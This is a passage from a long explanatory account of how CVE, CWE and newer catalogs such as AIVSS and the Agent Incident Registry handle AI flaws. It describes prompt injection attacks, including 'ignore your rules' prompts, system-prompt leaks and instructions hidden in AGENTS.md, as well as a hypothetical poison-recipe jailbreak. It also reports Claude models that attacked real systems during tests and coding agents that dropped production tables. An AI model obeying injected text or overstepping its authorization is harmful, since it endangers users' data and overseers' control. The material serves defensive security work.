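Under the funding provision, unspent money would no longer expire at the end of the fiscal year, which could carry the program through a late budget. Congress would still decide each year how much to provide, if anything. If the trouble in April 2025 was that CISA was slow to extend a contract, the provision wouldn't have prevented it. CISA would still need to hire someone to run the systems, unless it did the work itself, and it could be late with that contract too.

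Beardsley liked much of the amendment, though he admitted it might cost him the board seat he has held since 2017. He is "desperate" for a board with the authority to make the operator improve its website and raise the standards for records. His main worry was that other countries might start their own numbering systems if CVE became an explicit arm of the US government. The EUVD and GCVE show that Europeans can already do some of this. But other countries cooperate readily with NASA and with NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. CISA also has a lot of influence over CVE already because it pays for everything, so the amendment would partly make that existing power visible and put some limits on it.

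In August, CISA officials said that a law could strengthen the program's foundation but warned against rules that might keep it from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). Agencies usually prefer authority without conditions, but CVE's history gives the warning some weight. The program dropped its voting system, lengthened its IDs and handed most numbering to suppliers, all without asking Congress. Amendment 812, as Beardsley describes it, would leave such technical decisions to the program. However, it would fix the size and makeup of the board, which is harder to get right for decades ahead. A law written in 1999 would not have reserved seats for top-level Roots, because none existed.

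### Where the amendment stands

The House never voted on the amendment. Before members can debate a bill like this one, the Rules Committee proposes a rule setting which amendments they may consider, and the House has to approve it. The committee proposed a rule on June 29, 2026, and the House rejected it the next day. Beardsley, writing in July, thought the rule would have allowed Amendment 812, but DiMolfetta reported in August that the committee hadn't selected it.

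Both could be right if the committee dropped the amendment when it wrote a second rule. In any case, competition for a place on the House floor was stiff. Judging by the amendment's number, members submitted at least 812 amendments, but House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of amendments for the floor, numbers them only up to 320.

The House passed its defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212, and the Senate's version had stalled, according to The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes*. The Senate's draft didn't mention CVE either, according to Beardsley. Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December. Negotiators from the two chambers could in principle add the CVE provisions to the final text, though neither chamber had approved them.

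They would also face the Senate's dispute with CISA. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, has vowed to block renewal of another cybersecurity law unless Congress bars the agency from countering online disinformation. That 2015 law protects companies that share information about hacking threats with the government. Even though it was a statute, it expired briefly in 2025, and a stopgap measure now keeps it in force only until December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

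## 2020 to 2026: extending CVE and CWE to AI models and agents

While others argued over who should run CVE, the maintainers of CVE and CWE had to decide how much of AI to include. In March 2020, CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon, published an early vulnerability note on machine-learning classifiers, which sort inputs such as images into categories. Developers usually train classifiers by gradient descent, adjusting the model's numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. An attacker who can alter the input, for instance by putting a few stickers on a road sign, can often make such a classifier give the wrong answer.

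CERT/CC treated this whole class of attacks as one vulnerability. There was a case for this because the attacks exploit something nearly all these classifiers share, and a separate entry for each product would have repeated the same facts thousands of times. But there was no fixed version to install, and an administrator who looked up the note would have learned only that nearly every classifier was affected.

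Researchers at the same institute were also working on the wider problem. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) presented *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, a paper they had published the year before. Jonathan Spring and Christine Lai later argued in an article for CISA that software must be secure by design and that AI is "no exception." The CVE and CWE programs have largely taken the same approach, fitting AI into their existing lists and rules where possible.

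### Four weaknesses specific to AI

A CVE record should cite a cause from CWE, so CWE needed entries for the ways AI products go wrong. A working group on AI reviews proposed entries. Anyone can submit one through a public repository, according to Cisco, which helps lead the group through a company it bought. The members discuss whether the proposal is in scope, and if it is, CWE publishes it as a full entry.

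By April 2026 there were four such entries, listed in CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*:

| Entry | What the product does wrong | For example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | It doesn't properly handle inputs that someone has altered to fool an automated recognizer | A car reads a doctored stop sign as a speed limit |
| CWE-1426 | It doesn't properly check a generative model's output against its security, content or privacy policy | A program runs whatever command a model writes |
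| CWE-1427 | It builds prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's instructions | A chatbot obeys a user who types "ignore your rules" |
| CWE-1434 | It runs a model with settings that cause too many errors | A medical summarizer picks its words too randomly |

CWE-1039 covers much the same attacks as CERT/CC's note. CWE seems the better place for them because a mistake that recurs in thousands of products is a weakness, and a CWE entry doesn't need to give a version number or a patch.

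Contributors submitted material on prompt injection to CWE in March and August 2023, but CWE did not publish its prompt injection entry, CWE-1427, until late 2024, a few months after CWE-1426. CWE (2025) then announced major changes to CWE-1039.

In April 2026 MITRE also grouped the four with 13 general weaknesses that often turn up in AI products, in CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. Most of the 13 are older than today's AI products, including command injection, cross-site scripting and missing authorization checks. Another is deserialization of untrusted data, which in an AI product can mean that loading a model file runs code hidden in it. CWE explains this mix by saying that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities involve the same mistakes as other software.

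CWE 5.0, released in October 2026, added 16 weaknesses. It also lets an entry specify the stage of AI development at which a weakness arises or can be detected, according to CWE's *News & Events* (2026). None of the 16 seems to have been added to the AI-specific group, since CWE's list of changes shows no new relationships for that group.

One reason for the slow growth is that CWE classifies mistakes, while most AI security research describes attacks. MITRE wrote in April 2026 that it was still difficult to tell the two apart. "Prompt injection", for example, describes what the attacker does but not what the developer did wrong. Microsoft's record for the EternalBlue flaw had a similar problem because it listed "Remote Code Execution", the result of an attack, as the cause. *Position* (2024) cites research claiming that AI security is where cybersecurity was thirty years ago. That would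 have been about 1994, when software security had no shared list of flaws and no agreed way to classify them.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious instruction. In indirect prompt injection, someone else hides the instruction in material the model will read, as the stranger did in the email about the invoices.

CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, fits direct prompt injection better than indirect. Its definition concerns a model that can't distinguish the user's input from the developer's directives, but in the email case the user only asked for a summary and was the victim. According to the entry's usage guidance, another weakness might be the root cause if a product relied on third-party material that it shouldn't have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection." The guidance includes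 the same caveat for jailbreaks but doesn't suggest an alternative for either. However, the entry's longer description warns about malicious text from outside sources such as Wikipedia, so analysts could reasonably disagree about whether to use it for an indirect attack.

VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, had to make this choice in November 2026 for CVE-2026-123653, a flaw in the open-source program DeepSeek-Reasonix. Judging by the title of the published exploit, the attacker puts instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, and the program reads them and runs the attacker's commands. VulDB listed two causes, CWE-1427 and CWE-349 (accepting untrusted data along with trusted data). CWE-349 describes an indirect attack better, but it also applies to many products without a model.

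The word "neutralization" is also a problem. MITRE classifies CWE-1427 as a kind of command injection, the family that includes the phf flaw from the 1990s. A developer could fix phf by removing or escaping the characters with special meaning in a command, because the command language has a fixed set of them. English has no such set, so a developer can filter the input to reduce the risk but may never be able to neutralize it properly. Restricting what the model can do after a successful attack is often more useful. If the email agent couldn't send mail to strangers without approval, the hidden instruction would do much less damage.

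In late 2026, about two years after CWE-1427 came out, only 29 CVE records cited it. Some CNAs probably filed prompt injections under older CWE entries.

### The CVE test for a vulnerability

The CVE Program's rules don't have a separate test for AI. A CNA applies the general definition, which covers a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, as well as behavior that allows a violation of a security policy. Several of the more detailed rules, in the version that took effect in August 2026, matter a lot for models and agents:

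- A behavior with no security impact, such as giving an attacker more access, should not count as a vulnerability.
- Getting past a detection technique that is "inherently imperfect" should not count either, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or someone made a specific mistake in building it.
- Default settings that are surprising or directly exploitable should count, but a CNA may excuse defaults that are consistently documented and widely known.
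- An authorized user's own changes to the settings should not count if their effects are well documented or commonly understood.
- If a CNA still can't decide after an honest effort, it should assign an ID.

In 2024, the CVE Program's rules said only that insecure defaults should count as vulnerabilities. The rules have since added an exception for well-known defaults, so a supplier could now ship an agent with broad permissions, describe them clearly in the manual and argue that they don't warrant a CVE ID.

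CNAs, or at least the program's own advisers, disagreed about how to apply such rules to AI. In January 2025 a CVE working group on AI reported a survey with "surprisingly mixed results," which suggested that AI-related vulnerabilities were still hard to define (CVE Program, 2025). The group was drafting guidance on when to assign an ID, and the board wanted a blog post so that the guidance wouldn't surprise people (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). The program published a post on the subject that February.

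By October the group had a draft playbook for organizations that release products containing AI. It covered topics including prompt injection and flaws in loading model files. According to the CVE Program's minutes for that month, the group told the board that most of the problems come from the way applications use AI models, not from the models.

This view suits CVE because an application usually has a supplier, version numbers and patches. It is also partly right, since the developer of the email agent gave it the power to send mail and can remove that power without changing the model. But the developer can't make the model immune to hidden instructions. If the model's supplier releases a version that is easier to fool, every application built on it becomes less safe, even if its own code hasn't changed.

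A rule on products that use another product's functions makes the distinction more important. If the function can be used securely, each application that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE ID. If it can't, one ID covers them all. A CNA that isn't sure should assign separate IDs. Under the working group's view, each application with a prompt injection flaw therefore gets its own record. If a CNA concluded instead that nobody can safely let a model read untrusted text, it would have to assign one ID to all these applications, and the result would resemble CERT/CC's note.

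### What OpenAI and Anthropic will number

When an AI company becomes a CNA for its own products, it usually gets the first chance to apply these rules to them. OpenAI (2025) published its policy on November 20. OpenAI generally assigns IDs to exploitable, important vulnerabilities in software it distributes. The policy excludes misconfigurations and covers only flaws that come to light outside the company's normal internal security work.

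The policy also excludes what OpenAI calls "AI model safety vulnerabilities," such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around its usage policies. OpenAI asks people to report these through other channels. Most of them would fail CVE's security test anyway, so the exclusion by itself is reasonable. But a researcher who finds a serious jailbreak can't expect OpenAI to give it a public number.

The more doubtful exclusion concerns flaws on OpenAI's own servers, for which the company will "generally not" reserve an ID. OpenAI can fix such a flaw for all customers at once, with nothing for them to install, but they may still want to know whether an attacker could have read their data before the fix. The CVE Program expects some records of this kind, since it has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. Its rules also forbid a CNA from refusing an ID solely because a product runs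 in the cloud.

If OpenAI declines to assign a CVE ID to a flaw that is already public, its Root can have someone else assign one. This lets an outsider get around OpenAI's policy, but only for disclosed flaws, so flaws that OpenAI fixes quietly on its servers will mostly stay out of CVE.

Anthropic became a CNA on July 28, 2026. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) gives the company's scope as vulnerabilities in the software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. This scope sets out which products Anthropic may assign CVE IDs for, but doesn't settle whether a model's bad behavior is a vulnerability in the service that runs it. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a separate pilot for AI companies that find flaws in other people's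 software.

### How many CVE records involve AI

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. Nobody could read that many by hand, so Maugeri built a system of AI agents in which one agent classified an entry and another criticized the answer. The system sorted the entries into three groups:

| Group | Share of entries | Approximate number |
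|---|---|---|
| No connection to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| Ordinary vulnerabilities in the software used to build or run AI | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Attacks on AI itself ("adversarial AI") | 0.52% | 670 |

The system then matched the last group to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI. Some kinds of attack were underrepresented. Disclosures of attacks on AI had increased since 2024.

The smallest figure is the least certain. If the system had wrongly put just 0.5 percent of the entries unrelated to AI into the last group, it would have produced about 630 false results, almost as many as the group contains. CVE descriptions are also often too short to show whether a model was involved, and Maugeri recommends adding the full advisories in future work.

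About two-thirds of the AI-related entries were ordinary software flaws. This fits the working group's view that the models themselves are seldom the problem, but it is weak evidence for that view, because the CVE rules and policies like OpenAI's keep most misbehavior by models out of the list, however common it is.

### A prompt injection in a named product

The existing rules work best when a particular product leaks data. For example, CVE-2026-126767, published in November 2026, concerns a chat assistant in REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree Solutions. Anyone with an account can get the assistant to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer wrote, by telling it to ignore its rules.

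VulnCheck could assign the ID because its scope as a CNA extends beyond a single supplier. The flaw had been public since September 20. VulnCheck reserved the ID on November 11 and published the record ten minutes later, so most of the seven-week delay was presumably because nobody had asked for an ID. The record lists the product, the affected versions (up to 1.0.0) and the cause, CWE-1427, which fits because the flaw is a direct injection.

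Developers disagree about how much harm the leak does. Some treat a system prompt as secret, and others assume that users will see it sooner or later. VulnCheck was concerned that the prompt could help an attacker write better injections. It rated the loss of confidentiality as low and saw no other damage, which gives a CVSS score of 4.3. A leak of other customers' data would score higher, but a CNA could record it in the same way.

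The CVSS question about complexity is hard to answer for a model. VulnCheck answered "low," meaning the attack works reliably. If the attack worked on only one try in five, an analyst might answer "high," which would lower the score to 3.1. The difference may not matter to an attacker who can easily try again. The record also omits which model the assistant uses. If OpsTree switched to another model, the attack might stop working on the same version of REMS, or start working on a later version that had seemed safe.

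### A jailbreak that works on several models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its supplier trained it to refuse. Suppose a researcher writes a prompt that extracts poison recipes from models made by three suppliers.

A CNA would have good reasons to refuse an ID. The recipe could do terrible harm, but the prompt has no security impact in CVE's sense. The supplier could add that training a model to refuse is inherently imperfect, and that the rule on detection excludes ways of getting past such techniques. The researcher might answer that a technique that fails this easily is fundamentally ineffective, but the rules don't set a failure rate for deciding that.

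Someone would also have to measure the failure rate. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that problems in machine-learning models, unlike those in traditional software, have to meet thresholds of statistical validity. A prompt that works 60 times in 100 on one model and 3 times in 100 on another may not expose the same problem in both, and one successful conversation isn't enough to tell whether it does.

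If a CNA did accept the jailbreak, it would have to decide how many IDs to assign. Products that share vulnerable code share an ID, so two chatbots that run on the same model would presumably count once. Models from different suppliers don't share code in the ordinary sense, so a jailbreak that works on three of them would probably need three IDs. The three records could refer to one another, but CVE has no entry for the prompt itself. That is a drawback for defenders, who might want to test their own model against a prompt that has worked on others.

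The answer could change if one of the models ran an agent. If the same prompt made the email agent forward invoices to a stranger, it would clearly affect the security of a particular product, and the agent's supplier would have a much weaker case for refusing a CVE ID.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

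CVE could record only parts of this. If a model got in through an unknown flaw in a product that other companies also use, that flaw should get an ID. The misconfigured test setup should not, because CNAs aren't supposed to assign IDs to flaws in products that were never publicly available. The malicious package doesn't qualify either, because the rules exclude code written to do harm.

The models' behavior is harder to classify. No attacker exploited it, and there may be no faulty line of code behind it. But other people who run the same models would want to know that a model that has been told it is in a simulation may keep attacking despite signs that it isn't. If Anthropic or someone else can reproduce the behavior, it is an AI flaw, whether or not any CNA would call it a vulnerability. The break-ins are incidents and belong in an incident log.

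### An agent with more access than its task needs

The CVE test is hard to apply to an agent's access because the result depends on who granted that access. The coding agent Claude Code once shipped with an overly permissive list of commands it could run without asking. An attacker could use the list to read files and send their contents over the network. Because this was an insecure default in a product, it received an ID, CVE-2025-55284, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.4. CWE also has an entry for the general mistake, CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges. The entry gives "Excessive Agency", a term from the security group OWASP, as another name for it.

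If a company itself gives an agent too much access, there is no defective product. The company has made a documented change to the settings, and the CVE rules advise against calling that a vulnerability. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) argues that security teams should still record the excess access and treat it like a vulnerability until someone fixes it.

Their main example comes from a real, unnamed company. Three developers had turned off the setting that made their coding agents ask for approval before each command, because the requests interrupted their work. The developers' computers also held credentials for the company's live production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents issued DROP TABLE, which deletes a database table, in production.

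The deletions did no harm because both tables were temporary ones that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild. The company reviewed the commands, found that they were authorized and didn't treat them as incidents. But nothing in the setup would have stopped an agent from deleting an important table.

Salomon and colleagues call this an "agentic posture vulnerability," or APV. A setup qualifies if it meets four conditions:

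1. It persists after any single event.
2. It applies to a kind of task that the company approves or routinely expects.
3. The agent can do something with serious consequences.
4. That action goes beyond what the task authorizes, lacks a required check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence for the company to govern the agent's authority.

They reason that an agent can use the same excess access differently each time. It might delete a table today and copy a password or change a server tomorrow. Blocking DROP TABLE after the first event stops only that command, and closing the alert because no harm resulted fixes nothing. The company should therefore keep one record for the underlying setup and attach each event to it as evidence. In the example, the record would stay open until the developers' agents had read-only access to production by default and needed separate authorization to delete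 a table. Someone would then test every affected setup before closing the record.

The argument about changing actions is persuasive, but a security team could use it without adopting the new term. Salomon and colleagues accept that APVs build on known problems such as misconfiguration and excessive permissions, and that ordinary product defects should still get CVE IDs. A company could perhaps record APVs in the system it already uses for misconfigurations. Salomon and colleagues would reply that a finding such as "approvals disabled" leaves out the access to production that made it dangerous. A more careful description in the existing system might be enough to fix that.

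Their evidence is also limited. The two deletions were harmless, the records are confidential, and one company's experience can't show how common the problem is. All three authors work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for AI coding agents, so they have a commercial interest in companies seeing these setups as vulnerabilities. They propose ways to test the idea, such as comparing teams that use APV records with teams that only handle alerts, to see which assign more owners, close more problems and leave them open for less time. If the teams using APV records did no better, the records would only add paperwork.

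Two analysts might also disagree about whether a setup qualifies, because they would have to infer what the task authorized from the user's instructions, tickets and company policy, which can be incomplete or contradictory. The fourth condition also requires judgment, and if applied loosely, it could cover a large share of the coding agents now in use. That many entries could swamp a list, as MITRE feared entries for accounts without passwords would.

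The larger difficulty for a shared catalog is that an APV belongs to one company. Its record would list that company's credentials, repositories and policy exceptions, which would be useful to an attacker but of little use to anyone else. CVE-2017-0144 was worth publishing because the same flaw existed on computers all over the world. Other companies could learn from the general patterns. Salomon and colleagues describe six, including unreviewed plugins and development sessions that can reach production. These patterns are closer to CWE entries than to CVE records, and CWE-250 already partly covers them.

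## 2020 to 2026: separate catalogs for AI flaws and agent incidents

A prompt that gets poison recipes out of a model may never receive a CVE ID, and the same is true of a model's tendency to keep attacking real systems because its testers told it the systems were simulated. People who wanted a public record of such behavior had to start their own lists. The first lists date from before agents were common and cover many kinds of AI, from facial recognition to chatbots.

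### Three early lists

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. Sean McGregor presented it in a 2021 paper as a way to keep AI failures from repeating, and the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains it. Each entry covers one event and links to public reports about it. Entries include a pedestrian's death caused by an autonomous car and a wrongful arrest to which a facial recognition system contributed. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), a survey of sources on AI security, cites an MIT count of 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in the database by March 2026.

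Nearly every AIID entry has a title, a description, an approximate date, the organization that ran the system and the people harmed. Contributors can also classify the incident by the harm it did or by its technical cause. In one optional scheme, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, they record what the system was for, what kind of AI it used and why it failed. They can also state how sure they are and quote their evidence, which helps when the only source is a short news story. But Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill in these classifications inconsistently, so a reader can look up wrongful arrests but can't reliably count the incidents that had the same cause.

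MITRE's ATLAS catalogs attackers' methods. It is modeled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of how intruders operate in ordinary computer networks. An entry describes a technique, such as poisoning a model's training data, that may work against thousands of products. ATLAS is therefore useful for planning a defense or a test, but an administrator can't use it to find out which products need fixing.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), from the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, came closest to being a CVE for AI. Contributors submit flaws, and each gets a lasting ID and a short description. AVID separates vulnerabilities from reports, so several reports can support one vulnerability. Its taxonomy classifies flaws by what they affect (security, ethics or performance) and by which of six stages of development they arise in, from planning to deployment.

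When Krawczyk and colleagues looked at AVID's public list, it contained 13 vulnerabilities from 2022, 27 from 2023 and none since. It also contained ten reports, and they took the two from 2025 as a sign that the project was still active. That is a weak sign, since CVE publishes tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a year. One of the 2025 reports concerns a model that classifies text as positive or negative. Its verdict on the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" depended on the country. Someone had pointed this out on Twitter in March 2022.

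AVID depends on contributors who have no particular reason to continue, as did the Open Source Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project that closed in 2016. CVE could recruit suppliers because they had to announce flaws in their products anyway, but an AI company that fixes a biased model has no similar reason to report the bias to AVID.

### One report for many recipients

By 2025, many researchers who found a flaw in an AI system did not know where to report it. That year, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard forms for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI, along with rules of conduct for researchers. They wanted AI companies to accept reports of a broad range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. They also called for shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone the flaw affects. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often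 works on others, and the company that hears about it first has little reason to warn its competitors.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 existing reporting systems and introduces a working prototype of the shared infrastructure, a form that can send one report to many recipients. The table shows six of the 12 systems and the new form.

| Reporting form | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
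|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (security) | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any system | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| AIID | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
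| FLARE-AI | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents in any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Longpre and colleagues identified five problems with these forms:

- researchers often don't know that a form exists, or what happens to a report afterwards;
- each system accepts different kinds of flaws and sorts them differently;
- the forms ask for different information and often miss what the recipient needs;
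- recipients seldom pass reports on in a format that others can use;
- few forms warn about material that is illegal even to possess.

Missing information can be serious in a report of an AI flaw because the product's name doesn't identify what failed. "Claude" could mean any of several models, in several versions and modes, used through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product. Developers said they needed these details to fix a flaw, but most forms ask only for the model's name. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google ask whether the flaw is already public, although recipients considered this critical for deciding what to handle first.

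FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the third answer is yes, the form lists the authorities to contact and ends, since sending the evidence could itself be a crime. The first two answers determine which questions appear next. For the email agent that forwarded invoices to a stranger, both answers would be yes, so the form would show questions about the harm and the attacker. A reporter who is short of time can fill in only the six required fields.

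The form then suggests recipients, and the reporter chooses which of them get the report. If the report names a model, the suggestions include the model's developer, coordinators such as CERT/CC and databases such as AIID. A researcher whose poison prompt works on models from three suppliers could notify all three at once, even if none of them would give the prompt a CVE ID.

However, FLARE-AI distributes reports rather than cataloging them. By default it keeps no copy of a report, which protects details of unfixed flaws from theft but leaves the recipients to name the flaws. If five organizations receive the same report and each files it under its own number, people will again have to match the entries by hand, as they did with the phf flaw in 1998. A common identifier on each report would solve this if the recipients agreed to keep it.

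It is also too early to know whether the form works. Between June and August 2025, its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, and some security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found. Their complaints led to clearer wording and more "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later research to determine whether people report more flaws or companies fix them sooner. The coauthors include people from CERT and the Responsible AI Collaborative, which should help with adoption, and several organizations have committed to receiving reports, though a company that receives one doesn't have to act on it.

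### Categories for agents

FLARE-AI borrows its list of flaw types from OWASP, a nonprofit known for ranking the most important risks in web software. In December 2025 OWASP published a list for agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*:

| Code | Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do |
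| ASI02 | Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Someone abuses the agent's credentials or permissions |
| ASI04 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | A plugin, model or other component is malicious or altered |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code that it should never have been able to run |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False information in the agent's memory affects later work |
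| ASI07 | Insecure communication between agents | An attacker fakes or alters a message from one agent to another |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | A fault spreads to other agents or systems |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A person relies on a wrong or deceptive answer and acts on it |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its authority |

Hundreds of people contributed to the list, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote that the risks on it "are not theoretical." Their announcement gives a named example for six of the ten categories. It gives none for messages between agents, cascading failures or misplaced trust, although problems of these kinds may be harder to see from outside.

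The categories are about as general as CWE's, but they classify different aspects of a failure. Goal hijack is an attacker's action, supply chain is where the problem entered, and cascading failure is how far it spread, so one event can easily belong to all three. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalog of agent failures, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) assigned these codes to 451 records, 350 of which received more than one. Multiple codes are fine for searching, but counts for each category would depend heavily on how many codes the person classifying the records tended to assign.

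Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses, published a list of agent failure modes in April 2025. It divides them by whether they threaten security or safety, and by whether they are new to agents or familiar from other AI. For example, one agent impersonating another is a new security failure, while hallucination is a familiar safety failure. The division helps a security team see which problems it already knows how to handle. It also includes failures without an attacker, which a list for security specialists can easily neglect. Microsoft's list cites an earlier OWASP document, so the two aren't independent evidence of what can go wrong.

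### Working out an AIVSS score

A separate OWASP project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), rates the severity of flaws in AI agents. It released version 0.8 on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The project argues that an agent's abilities can make an ordinary flaw much worse. For example, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query is already dangerous in a tool that only displays reports. An agent with the same flaw might read the whole database, work out what is valuable and email it to a competitor.

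AIVSS therefore starts from the flaw's CVSS score and adds points for what the agent can do. It requires version 4 of CVSS, which rates damage to the flawed system separately from damage to other systems. An assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten abilities or traits. The added points, or uplift, are a share of the distance between the CVSS score and 10:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

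AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 if the agent has weak safeguards or none, 0.83 if it has partial ones and 0.67 if it has strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker talks to a long-running online assistant over many sessions and gradually shifts its goal, until it gives users inaccurate answers. The attack is difficult and does limited damage, so the CVSS score is only 2.1. OWASP rates the assistant as follows:

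| Factor | Value | OWASP's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without human approval | 0.5 | The attack needs a continuing conversation |
| Controls outside tools | 0 | The assistant only provides information |
| Takes instructions in ordinary language | 1 | The attack consists entirely of language |
| Uses its surroundings to decide | 1 | Earlier conversation affects its goal |
| Behaves unpredictably | 1 | Its answers to the attacker vary a lot |
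| Is hard to audit | 1 | Monitoring doesn't reveal the change |
| Remembers past sessions | 1 | The attacker can build on earlier sessions |
| Changes identity or role | 0 | Not relevant here |
| Works with other agents | 0 | Not relevant here |
| Changes itself | 1 | It updates its own goal |

The factors add up to 6.5. With a demonstrated attack and no safeguards, the uplift is:

(10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

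Adding this to 2.1 gives 7.08, so the AIVSS score is 7.1. CVSS rates the flaw as low and AIVSS rates it as high.

In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for instance by shortening its memory or adding human oversight, because most of the score comes from the agent rather than the flaw. This is sensible for the same reason that it helps to stop the email agent from writing to strangers.

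The score itself is harder to defend. OWASP's rubric gives an agent 0.5 for self-modification if it can only update its own prompts or configuration, and 1 if it can alter its tools or run new code. The assistant in the example changes only its goal, so 0.5 seems at least as reasonable as 1. Its score would then be 6.7, which is medium. OWASP tells users to ignore small differences in score and go by the severity band, but here half a point on one factor changes the band.

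AIVSS scores also cluster near the top of the scale. Across OWASP's ten examples, CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and three are critical, while AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0 and seven are critical. A demonstrated flaw with a CVSS score of zero would get an AIVSS score of 6.3 in an agent with a factor sum of 6.5 and no safeguards. If most flaws are rated critical, the scores won't help a company much in deciding which to fix first.

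Strong safeguards can bring an agent's AIVSS score below its CVSS score, even though OWASP describes the CVSS score as a "floor." This happens because the mitigation factor reduces the whole sum, not just the uplift. OWASP's first example, an agent that an attacker uses to infect a company's internal systems, has a CVSS score of 9.4 and an AIVSS score of 9.9. With strong safeguards, the AIVSS score would fall to 6.6. A well-protected agent may deserve a lower score, but the CVSS score isn't a floor if the AIVSS score can fall below it.

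OWASP calls the lowest mitigation factor provisional and plans to adjust it as organizations report their experience. FIRST, by contrast, fitted CVSS's constants to expert judgments of real vulnerabilities. The AIVSS team is also drafting a decision tree based on SSVC, CISA's method for judging urgency. That may be more useful than a better formula, because two companies can give the same agent different permissions and so may need to respond differently to the same flaw.

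### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues compiled the Agent Incident Registry (AIR) to record what has happened with agents, including self-driving cars and other physical systems. It contained 487 records when they froze it for analysis on September 5, 2026. To qualify, an event must involve an agent that acted, was the target of an attack specific to AI, gave advice that a person followed, or went through a limited security test. The event must also involve something particular to agents, such as tools or delegated authority. The registry excludes generic jailbreaks that produce only text, deepfakes, studies of bias and disputes over training data, so most of what AVID was built for is outside its scope.

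The team searched 17 kinds of sources, including CVE records, company disclosures, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each has an ID, such as AIR-2025-0061, that the team promises never to reuse. A campaign that spreads hundreds of malicious plugins counts as one record, and so does the loss of one employee's files. When attackers later exploit a flaw that already has a record, the attacks can get a second record. AIR's editors therefore have to decide when to split and merge records, much as CVE's did in 2001.

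Each record needs a working link and a supporting quotation. The quotation proves only that someone made the claim. The team considers 30 records less certain because they rely on secondhand accounts. Another 52 leads remain in quarantine because the team could not retrieve a source for them.

For each record, the main fields cover:

- how the event became public;
- whether a real person or organization suffered harm;
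- whether the agent acted, was the target or only advised someone;
- how independently it acted during the event;
- what kind of system was involved and how the trouble began;
- which safeguards were in place and whether they held.

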